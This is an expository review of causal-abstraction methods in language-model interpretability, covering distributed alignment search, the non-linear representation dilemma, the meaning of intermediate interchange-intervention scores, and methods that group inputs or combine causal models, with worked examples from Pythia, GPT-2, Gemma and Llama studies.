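Researchers have found weekdays arranged in a circle in language models, and numbers arranged in a helix. Some features therefore need more than one direction, but this doesn't rule out DAS. A circle lies in a plane, so swapping both coordinates in that plane moves the base's point to the source's. *Arithmetic in the Wild* transferred months and weekdays by swapping eight-dimensional subspaces. A linear swap has trouble when the algorithm needs to change only part of what the angle encodes, such as the season but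 not the month's place within it.

The "onion" codes in small recurrent networks are a harder case because they store items at different magnitudes instead of in different directions. In a simplified example, a network stores the digits $a$ and $b$ as the vector $(10a + b,\ 0)$. If the base holds 4 and 7 and the source holds 8 and 2, their vectors are $(47, 0)$ and $(82, 0)$. Transferring only the second digit to the base should give $(42, 0)$. But swapping any linear subspace gives a first number between 47 and 82, so no rotation can produce 42.

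A non-linear map can separate the digits in two steps. For a vector $(u, v)$, first add the tens digit of $u$ to $v$, then subtract $10v$ from $u$:

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (47, 0) | (47, 4) | (7, 4) |
| Source | (82, 0) | (82, 8) | (2, 8) |

Copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives $(2, 4)$. Undoing the two steps in reverse order gives $(42, 4)$ and then $(42, 0)$, as required.

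Each step changes one number by an amount that depends only on the other, so the step is easy to undo. Reversible networks consist of many such steps, with small neural networks computing the amounts. Sutter and colleagues used reversible networks as their non-linear maps.

### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Maps of this kind could find variables that DAS misses. However, Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function of each layer, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. The theorem covers swaps that insert states the network itself computes, as interchange interventions do. It rests on five assumptions:

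- **The inputs are countable.** One could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, as is possible for texts and digital images.
- **No layer loses information about the input.** Two different inputs never produce the same activations. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely have this property, if one ignores rounding. Their proof covers all token positions of a layer together, and they conjecture that it also holds for the last position alone.
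- **Every layer can lead to every output.** For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the rest of the network give that answer. Some language models may have tokens that can never get the highest score, but this seems to be rare.
- **The network is large enough.** It has a coordinate for each variable, in an order that fits the algorithm, and at least one spare coordinate in each layer.
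- **The network solves the task.** It gives the right answer on every input.

The proof constructs a map that works like a lookup table. Take the addition task again, and number the inputs so that 17+25 is input 1 and 30+47 is input 2. The map represents each state by writing the number of its input in every coordinate. With one coordinate for the carry and one spare, the two states become $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 2)$. Swapping the first coordinate produces two new combinations:

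| Coordinates | What they stand for | Required output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 17+25 without a swap | 42 |
| (2, 2) | 30+47 without a swap | 77 |
| (2, 1) | 17+25 with the carry from 30+47 | 32 |
| (1, 2) | 30+47 with the carry from 17+25 | 87 |

No input produces $(2, 1)$, so the map can assign it to any unused activation state. The two numbers identify the source and the base, which is enough to work out the algorithm's answer. The map therefore assigns $(2, 1)$ to a state that makes the network output 32, and $(1, 2)$ to a state that makes it output 87.

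To stay invertible, the map needs a different state for every combination. There are always enough states, because a small enough change to a state leaves the answer the same. Each answer therefore has a whole region of states, which contains uncountably many points, while there are only countably many combinations. The proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

The network in this construction doesn't need to compute a carry, because the map does the arithmetic. The network supplies a label for each input and a way to produce each answer. For an algorithm with a different intermediate variable, the map would assign different outputs to the last two rows.

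The assumption that the network solves the task matters only when there is no swap, because the map and its inverse then cancel and the network gives its ordinary answer. This suggests that a map could also produce the predicted answers in a network that fails the task, if the base and source inputs differ.

### Reversible maps in small networks

Sutter and colleagues tested how close trainable maps come to this extreme. They began with the hierarchical equality task, on which Geiger and colleagues had first tested DAS. They compared groups of individual neurons, rotations, and ten-layer reversible networks. They trained each map on 1.28 million swaps and tested it on 10,000 new ones.

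Matching the variables to individual neurons generally worked worst. Rotations found the two comparisons in the first layer but did much worse in the third, whereas reversible networks reached nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in every layer. The 75% limit on rotations in the third layer doesn't apply to non-linear maps, because they can recombine the source's part and the base's part before the output weights add them up. The low score for rotations therefore didn't show that the information was gone, only that the comparisons were not in separate linear subspaces.

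The reversible networks also succeeded on an equality network with random, untrained weights, where they should have failed. The most complex maps reached an IIA of more than 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Simpler maps caught up only as the network learned the task.

Another experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to compare three pairs of objects. If $P$, $Q$ and $R$ stand for "the first pair matches", "the second pair matches" and "the third pair matches", the answer is

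$$(P \text{ and } Q) \text{ or } (Q \text{ and } R) \;=\; Q \text{ and } (P \text{ or } R).$$

The left side suggests an algorithm with the variables "$P$ and $Q$" and "$Q$ and $R$", while the right side suggests one with the variables $Q$ and "$P$ or $R$". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the first pair of variables in its second layer and another to hold the second pair. They then froze the networks and searched for both algorithms in each. The table gives the approximate IIA in the second layer. A swap with no effect would score 50%.

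| Algorithm built into the network | Map | IIA for that algorithm | IIA for the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$P$ and $Q$", "$Q$ and $R$" | Rotation | 100% | 75% |
| "$P$ and $Q$", "$Q$ and $R$" | Reversible network | 100% | Nearly 100% |
| $Q$, "$P$ or $R$" | Rotation | 100% | 65% |
| $Q$, "$P$ or $R$" | Reversible network | 100% | 100% |

Only the rotations distinguished the algorithm that training had built into the network from the one it had not. This is stronger evidence against flexible maps than a high score in an ordinary network would be, because an ordinary network might really contain the second algorithm in a form that rotations miss.

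In practice, reversible networks failed to match some algorithms. On the equality task, they scored about 50% for an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, just as rotations did. The theorem assumes that different inputs produce different states, and this seemed to hold, since Sutter and colleagues found no two identical states among 1.28 million inputs. But the differences between objects had become tiny. In the third layer, the closest states with the same two comparison results were about 0.0003 apart, compared with about 0.015 for states with different results.

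When trained on only 1,000 swaps, the map reached over 99% on those swaps. With the full training set, it did not exceed 55% even on the training data. The map apparently had enough capacity to memorize the small set but not the full one.

### Matching an algorithm to an untrained language model

The language-model experiments used a version of indirect object identification (IOI). After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the correct continuation is "Juana". The algorithm has one true-or-false variable, which is true if the giver is the first person named. The algorithm outputs the second name if the variable is true and the first name otherwise.

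Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in the middle layer of four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, swapping half of the coordinates. Only the two larger models learned the task, but reversible networks matched the algorithm to all four, and did so perfectly when the models had random weights. In the two smaller models, IIA was lower after training than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the activations of small models become concentrated in a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to use.

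They also followed the largest model through training. The model began to solve the task after about 3,000 steps, but an eight-layer reversible network gave nearly perfect IIA from the start. A four-layer network did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Networks with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later. Rotations approached perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their scores followed the model's accuracy much more closely than the reversible networks' scores did.

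The test sentences were new, but their names had also appeared in training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the reversible network failed on the untrained model. On the trained model it was still perfect, and a rotation did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had probably learned how to treat particular names, much like the lookup table in the proof.

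Testing on new names exposed the false match, but held-out inputs don't always do so. In the equality task, every test object was a new list of random numbers, and reversible networks still exceeded 80% on an untrained network. A flexible map can apparently learn to compare two objects by itself, and that rule also works on new objects.

The theorem is therefore a limited guide to practice, though the experiments show that the problem is real. It guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find one from limited data or that the map will work on new inputs. For 10,000 different sums, the table in the proof would need almost 100 million entries for swaps. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

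### The dilemma and the debate about probes

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network uses, but if they allow any map, they can find variables that the network doesn't have. Between these extremes, IIA tends to rise with the complexity of the map, and there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

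The same difficulty arose earlier with probes. A linear probe may be too weak to find the carry. A probe with several layers can compute the carry from the digits, so its success doesn't show that the network computed it. Researchers proposed several remedies:

- comparing the probe's accuracy with its accuracy on arbitrary labels
- reporting accuracy together with the probe's complexity
- measuring how compactly the probe and its errors can describe the labels
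- training probes without labels

Sutter and colleagues consider the debate unresolved. Interventions test whether the network acts on the information, but they may not resolve the debate either. A flexible map also determines which state the later layers receive, so it can supply the computation as well as read the result. Some of the remedies proposed in the debate also apply to interventions. For example, Arora and colleagues had already used arbitrary labels to compute the selectivity of DAS in CausalGym.

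Philosophers have debated a similar problem in work on triviality arguments. If we can pair physical states with computational states however we like, even a rock implements every computation. One reply is that the pairing must also hold for what the system would have done in other circumstances. Causal abstraction includes a requirement of this kind, but the theorem shows that the requirement is not enough if the map is unrestricted. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), by Geiger, Harding and Icard, cites the dilemma paper alongside work on triviality arguments.

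### Tests that cannot fail

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) appeared a few months before the theorem and describes a more general way in which a causal test can become empty. In its example, Sofia believes that $A$ causes $B$, and predicts that setting $B$ to 5 will leave $A$ unchanged. Omar does something that makes $B$ equal to 5, but $A$ changes too. Sofia replies that Omar must have intervened on $A$ as well, and asks him to try again. She accepts an experiment only if the result agrees with her prediction, so no experiment can refute it.

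Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under such a rule, every causal model that fits the ordinary observations also passes every interventional test. An unrestricted alignment map makes the test circular in a similar way. Training defines "setting the carry to 0" as whichever change to the activations produces the predicted answer, so any algorithm that gives the right answers without interventions can pass.

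Jørgensen and colleagues consider neural networks a favorable case for causal abstraction because it is clear what intervening on a neuron means. But that doesn't establish which variable of the algorithm the change corresponds to. For causal models in general, one solution they propose is to count only the least complex action with the intended direct effect as an intervention. They note that this requires a theory of how complex an action is. A rule that favored simple alignment maps would need a comparable measure, and the dilemma remains unresolved without one.

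### What a linear map can rule out

Restricting the map to rotations is one answer to the dilemma, because the claim that a linear match exists can turn out to be false. Rotations failed to match the IOI algorithm to untrained Pythia models, and in networks whose algorithm was known, the wrong algorithm scored clearly lower with rotations. Rotations also have far less capacity to store a lookup table. A 16-direction subspace in Gemma-2 2B has about 37,000 values to learn, while the lookup table for the sums has 100 million entries.

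Even a linear match may not be trustworthy. In some of the Pythia experiments, rotations reached a higher IIA than the model's accuracy on the task, so Sutter and colleagues warn that a rotation may also partly learn the task. In earlier tests, rotations also scored above chance on wide networks with random weights.

The results also don't establish that networks store variables linearly. Rotations scored higher as the Pythia model got better at the task, which makes the linear hypothesis intuitively appealing. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument, and DAS can't test the hypothesis by itself because it assumes the hypothesis is true. They recommend using linear maps where there is reason to think the variable is linear, and otherwise examining how IIA changes with the complexity of the map.

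Steele, Wen and Han (2026) designed their study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, to respond directly to the theorem. They asked how a model separates what is true in different contexts, as in "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They used DAS to find a subspace that determines which of the two colors the model gives. They tested three models with about 3 billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Pythia and Falcon families.

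Their first safeguard is to use a linear map with few directions, and four or fewer were enough to control the model's answer. Their second is to report only how much the learned subspace outperforms two controls. One control measures how often the swap changes the answer through leakage rather than by isolating a mechanism, and the other uses random subspaces.

The random-subspace control rules out the possibility that any subspace of the same size would work. It doesn't measure how much training alone can achieve, because the random subspaces aren't trained to change the answer. Running DAS with the same settings on an untrained model or on shuffled labels measures that more directly.

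Steele and colleagues also rely on two predictions that a subspace fitted only to its training examples would be unlikely to meet. First, a subspace trained on one kind of context, such as beliefs, also controlled the answer for others, such as fiction and the past. The three model families scored between 0.71 and 0.89 on the paper's index of transfer. Like the test with new names, this transfer tests whether the map still works when the details it could have memorized have changed. Second, in a separate task where the model had to apply a rule assigning objects to recipients by color, one subspace affected the color the model reported and a different one affected the recipient it inferred.

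## What does a score between chance and perfect mean?

Most searches for a causal variable end with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) between chance and 100%. Suppose a site scores 78% on a test where a swap with no effect would score 53%. The failures could be noise, or the hypothesis could be wrong but agree with the network on many pairs, or it could be right for some inputs and wrong for others. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an IIA of 70% means that an analysis is mostly successful or completely misleading.

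Sampling error is the easiest explanation to rule out. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats IIA as an estimate of the score over all possible swaps. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of that score if the number of independent swaps $n$ satisfies

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

About 2,050 swaps give a margin of 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. The researcher has to fix the number of swaps in advance, because stopping when the result looks good makes the reported margin too narrow. More swaps will not show what the score would be on a different mixture of pairs.

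Even an exact average doesn't show which swaps fail. If every swap had a 22% chance of failing, IIA would be 78%. It would also be 78% if swaps always worked between inputs from a group containing 88.3% of the data and never worked otherwise, since $0.883^2 = 0.78$. In the second case, the hypothesis would be exactly right for most inputs.

### Linking inputs that can exchange states

Li and colleagues tell these cases apart by recording which pairs of inputs succeed. They take inputs that the model answers correctly and use distributed alignment search (DAS) or full-vector patching to find a candidate site. For each pair of inputs, they run swaps at that site in both directions and link the two inputs if both swaps give the predicted answer. If a hypothesis holds exactly for a group of inputs, every pair in the group will be linked.

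The idea goes back to Geiger and colleagues' 2020 search in BERT. Their consistent group of 98 examples contained only 13 of the dataset's 69 more specific words (such as "dog", as opposed to "mammal"), so it was not a random sample. In their 2021 study, they began counting a group only if at least one swap within it should change the answer, because otherwise a site with no effect would pass.

If every swap had to work, a single failure would exclude an input from an otherwise consistent group, so Li and colleagues require links between only 98% of the pairs. Finding the largest such group exactly would take too long, so they start a group from each of the ten inputs with the most links. At each step, they add the input that keeps the share of linked pairs highest, and they stop when any addition would bring it below 98%. They keep the largest group and can then search the remaining inputs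 for another.

If failures were random, this search would find only small groups. With an IIA of 78%, a sample of 512 inputs would almost certainly contain no fully linked group of 20, because all 380 swaps within the group would have to succeed.

The last step is to train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. Its features can be labels chosen by the researcher or features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If the classifier predicts accurately on new inputs, the groups reflect a real difference between inputs rather than an accident of the sample.

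### A site that holds part of the answer

Li and colleagues demonstrate the method on a small logic task. The input is six tokens, $t_0$ to $t_5$, and the answer depends on three comparisons:

$$o_1: t_2 \neq t_4, \qquad o_2: t_0 \neq t_5, \qquad o_3: t_1 = t_3.$$

The answer is "true" if $(o_1 \text{ and } o_2)$ or $o_3$ holds, where each $o_i$ is a comparison that is true about half the time. GPT-2 Small was fine-tuned on questions and answers alone until it was 99.7% accurate, so the training did not specify which intermediate steps to use.

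The first hypothesis was deliberately crude, with the final answer as its only variable. As expected, DAS found the answer almost perfectly at the end of the prompt. It also found a direction at an earlier site, position 77 in layer 7, with an IIA of about 78%.

A site that held only $o_3$ would produce nearly this score. After a swap, the network would combine the source's $o_3$ with the base's "$o_1$ and $o_2$", while the hypothesis predicts the source's complete answer:

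| "$o_1$ and $o_2$" in base | "$o_1$ and $o_2$" in source | $o_3$ in source | Network's answer | Predicted answer | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | Either | True | True | True | 50% |
| False | False | False | False | False | 28% |
| True | True | False | True | True | 3% |
| False | True | False | False | True | 9% |
| True | False | False | True | False | 9% |

If the three comparisons are independent, the first three rows make up 81% of pairs, close to the observed 78%. The failures occur only when base and source differ in "$o_1$ and $o_2$", so they are not random.

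The graph showed this division. In the main group that Li and colleagues found, "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is false, so the answer is $o_3$. In the other group, "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is true. Swaps worked well within each group but often failed between them.

Success within the second group means little, because the answer there is always "true" and no swap should change it. The evidence comes from swaps within the first group, which often change the answer as they should, and from the failures of swaps between the groups.

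The order of the prompt also suggests that the site holds only $o_3$. If the equals sign at the end is position 81 and each comma is one token, position 77 is the comma after $t_3$. At that position the model has not processed $t_4$ or $t_5$, so it can't have computed $o_1$ or $o_2$.

### Repeating the search

The split suggests adding "$o_1$ and $o_2$" to the hypothesis as a variable. DAS found an almost perfect match for this variable at position 81 in layer 7, and again found a weaker match earlier, at position 78 in layer 5. Li and colleagues built a new graph for the weaker site. In the main group, $o_1$ was always false, which suggested splitting the variable into $o_1$ and $o_2$.

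This group is weaker evidence than the one in the first round. If $o_1$ is false, "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is false too, so the swaps should never change the answer, and a site with no effect would also pass. However, a separate DAS search supports the conclusion, because it located $o_1$ at this site and $o_3$ at the site from the first round.

The two rounds lead from the answer back to the full algorithm, in which the model first combines $o_1$ with $o_2$ and then adds $o_3$. Another formula gives the same answer on every input:

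$$(o_1 \text{ and } o_2) \text{ or } o_3 \;=\; (o_1 \text{ or } o_3) \text{ and } (o_2 \text{ or } o_3).$$

A model using the right-hand side would store "$o_1$ or $o_3$" and "$o_2$ or $o_3$". When $o_3$ is true in the source, both values are true regardless of $o_1$ and $o_2$, so a site that held only these values could not then transfer "$o_1$ and $o_2$". DAS found a site that transfers it almost perfectly, so Li and colleagues conclude that the model uses the left-hand side.

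They describe this as recovering the hypothesis from scratch, but they already knew the three comparisons and used them to describe the groups. In a task where nobody knows the relevant features, someone would have to work out what the inputs in each group have in common.

### Positions in a list

The second test examined the positional hypothesis again, using Gemma-2 2B and lists of ten groups such as "John fills a cup with beer". Whole-vector swaps at layer 15 linked only 24% of pairs among 512 prompts. The main group of prompts consisted mostly of questions about the first three positions and the last, so the graph showed the U-shaped pattern without a separate check of each position.

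Li and colleagues then used classifiers to select new inputs on which the hypothesis should hold:

| Classifier's features | IIA among selected inputs | Linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the group in question | 90% | 81% |
| SAE features | 98% | 97% |

These successes are not trivial, because a swap with no effect would score only about 25%. This assumes the four positions are equally common, so that about three-quarters of the swaps between them should change the answer. The better result with SAE features suggests that position alone does not determine where the hypothesis holds. But the two scores don't show how many inputs each classifier selected, and a stricter classifier can raise IIA by keeping fewer of them.

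### The language of a city

In the third test, Li and colleagues used multi-task DAS to isolate a city's language from its other attributes in the RAVEL benchmark. They trained the subspace in layer 14 of Llama-3.1 8B, using five times as many pairs about language as about the other attributes. Even so, IIA on held-out pairs was only 14.3%.

About 10% of pairs had links, concentrated in two groups of cities, one English-speaking and one Spanish-speaking. IIA was about 98% within each group and very low among the remaining cities. A classifier using SAE features predicted the groups with 90% accuracy, although its most important features were only loosely related to the languages.

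Li and colleagues conclude that multi-task DAS separated language from the other attributes only by losing most of the information about language, leaving a few coarse clusters. But swapping one English-speaking city for another should leave the answer as "English", so a subspace with no effect would also score close to 100% within that group. The results therefore don't show that the subspace represents even English and Spanish. The safeguard from 2021 would exclude any group with only one language. Counting how many failed swaps left the answer unchanged would also help to settle whether the subspace represents these languages.

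Multi-task DAS can fail this way because half of its loss rewards leaving other answers unchanged, which a subspace with no effect does perfectly. Averaging the scores for the two goals can also hide the failure. A subspace that transferred the language 14% of the time and never disturbed another attribute would still average 57%.

### One task, several mechanisms

Research on circuits offers independent evidence that a good average score can hide several mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) measured how much of a model's preference for the right answer survives when only the circuit works normally, with a score of 1 meaning all of it. In Llama-3.1 8B, a circuit found on addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on questions about which object is in which box. A circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks scored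 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. Most of its connections came from the circuits found on each task separately, so the high scores did not mean that the tasks share a mechanism.

Even within one task, a circuit may work on some inputs and not others. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of tasks and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Across three models, each variant's circuit worked on the other for only 43 of 136 pairs. For 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other variant, which could mean that one mechanism includes the other. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

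Rai and colleagues also group inputs, but by which connections appear to matter for each input. This requires no causal model, so researchers can use it to decide where to look for different mechanisms before they have a hypothesis about what those mechanisms compute.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

When a hypothesis fails on some inputs, a different hypothesis may explain them. Pîslar and colleagues combine several causal models and assign each input to one of them.

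In one experiment, GPT-2 Small was fine-tuned to add three numbers, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, each from 1 to 10. At a given point in its computation, the model might still have the three numbers separate, have added two of them, or have the total. Suppose the base input is 4+2+8 and the source input is 3+9+5. Replacing the base's value of $X$ with the source's should give 3+2+8 = 13, replacing $X+Y$ should give 12+8 = 20, and replacing the total should give 17.

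With 256-dimensional subspaces covering all token positions, DAS found the separate numbers through layer 4 and only the total at layer 11. Between those layers, every hypothesis about separate numbers or partial sums had an intermediate IIA. The partial sum $X+Y$ scored higher than $Y+Z$ or $X+Z$, probably because the model can add the first two numbers before it reads the third. Pîslar and colleagues propose that at these intermediate layers the model has reached different stages of the addition for different inputs.

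A combined causal model uses a set of rules to assign an algorithm to each input. For example, it might add $X$ and $Y$ first when $X$ is at most 3, add $Y$ and $Z$ first when $X$ is between 4 and 6, and compute the total directly when $X$ is larger. On each input, only the assigned algorithm's variables are active.

The hypothesis that a site holds the total is trivial, because it predicts the source's answer after every swap and says nothing about intermediate steps. Assigning all inputs to it guarantees a perfect score but explains nothing. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report IIA together with the strength of the hypothesis:

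$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of inputs assigned to the trivial algorithm}}{\text{number of possible inputs}}.$$

To assign the inputs, they first build a graph for each algorithm, as Li and colleagues later did, but they count a pair as half a success if only one direction works. They choose a minimum IIA and find the algorithm that can cover the most inputs at that level. They then remove those inputs and repeat the search with the rest. A lower minimum lets the hypothesis cover more inputs but allows more failed swaps. The resulting IIA includes only swaps between inputs assigned to the same algorithm.

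In layer 7 of the addition model, combinations covered more inputs than single algorithms when the minimum IIA was 90% or higher. A second task used logical expressions such as "not ((not $X$) and $Y$)", with 64 possible inputs. In layer 10, at an IIA of 100%, single algorithms covered about half of the inputs or fewer, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When the minimum was 80%, both single algorithms and combinations covered every input.

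The 75% is less impressive than it looks. For the variable that records whether $X$ has a "not" in front of it, half of the inputs share the same value. Swaps among them should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would get that half right. A second true-or-false variable could account for half of the remainder in the same way, for a total of 75%. Only the 88% exceeds this baseline. The addition task is a better test because each number has ten possible values, so inputs that share a value make up only a tenth of the total.

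### Limits of dividing the inputs

Both approaches need a candidate algorithm and a site before the search begins, so Li and colleagues call theirs a structured search for programs, not a general solution to interpretability. They mostly tested hypotheses with one variable. With several interacting variables, small errors may accumulate until no large group remains consistent. The number of swaps grows with the square of the number of inputs, so a graph of 512 prompts requires about 262,000 swaps.

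Pîslar and colleagues tested only two toy tasks in a small model, and they suggest that better search procedures could assign inputs to algorithms more accurately. Their greedy search returns a list of inputs for each algorithm, but not a rule that explains why the model would treat those inputs differently. With enough algorithms to choose from, such a list could fit successes that happened by chance. Li and colleagues' classifier partly addresses this problem because it has to predict which group new inputs belong to.
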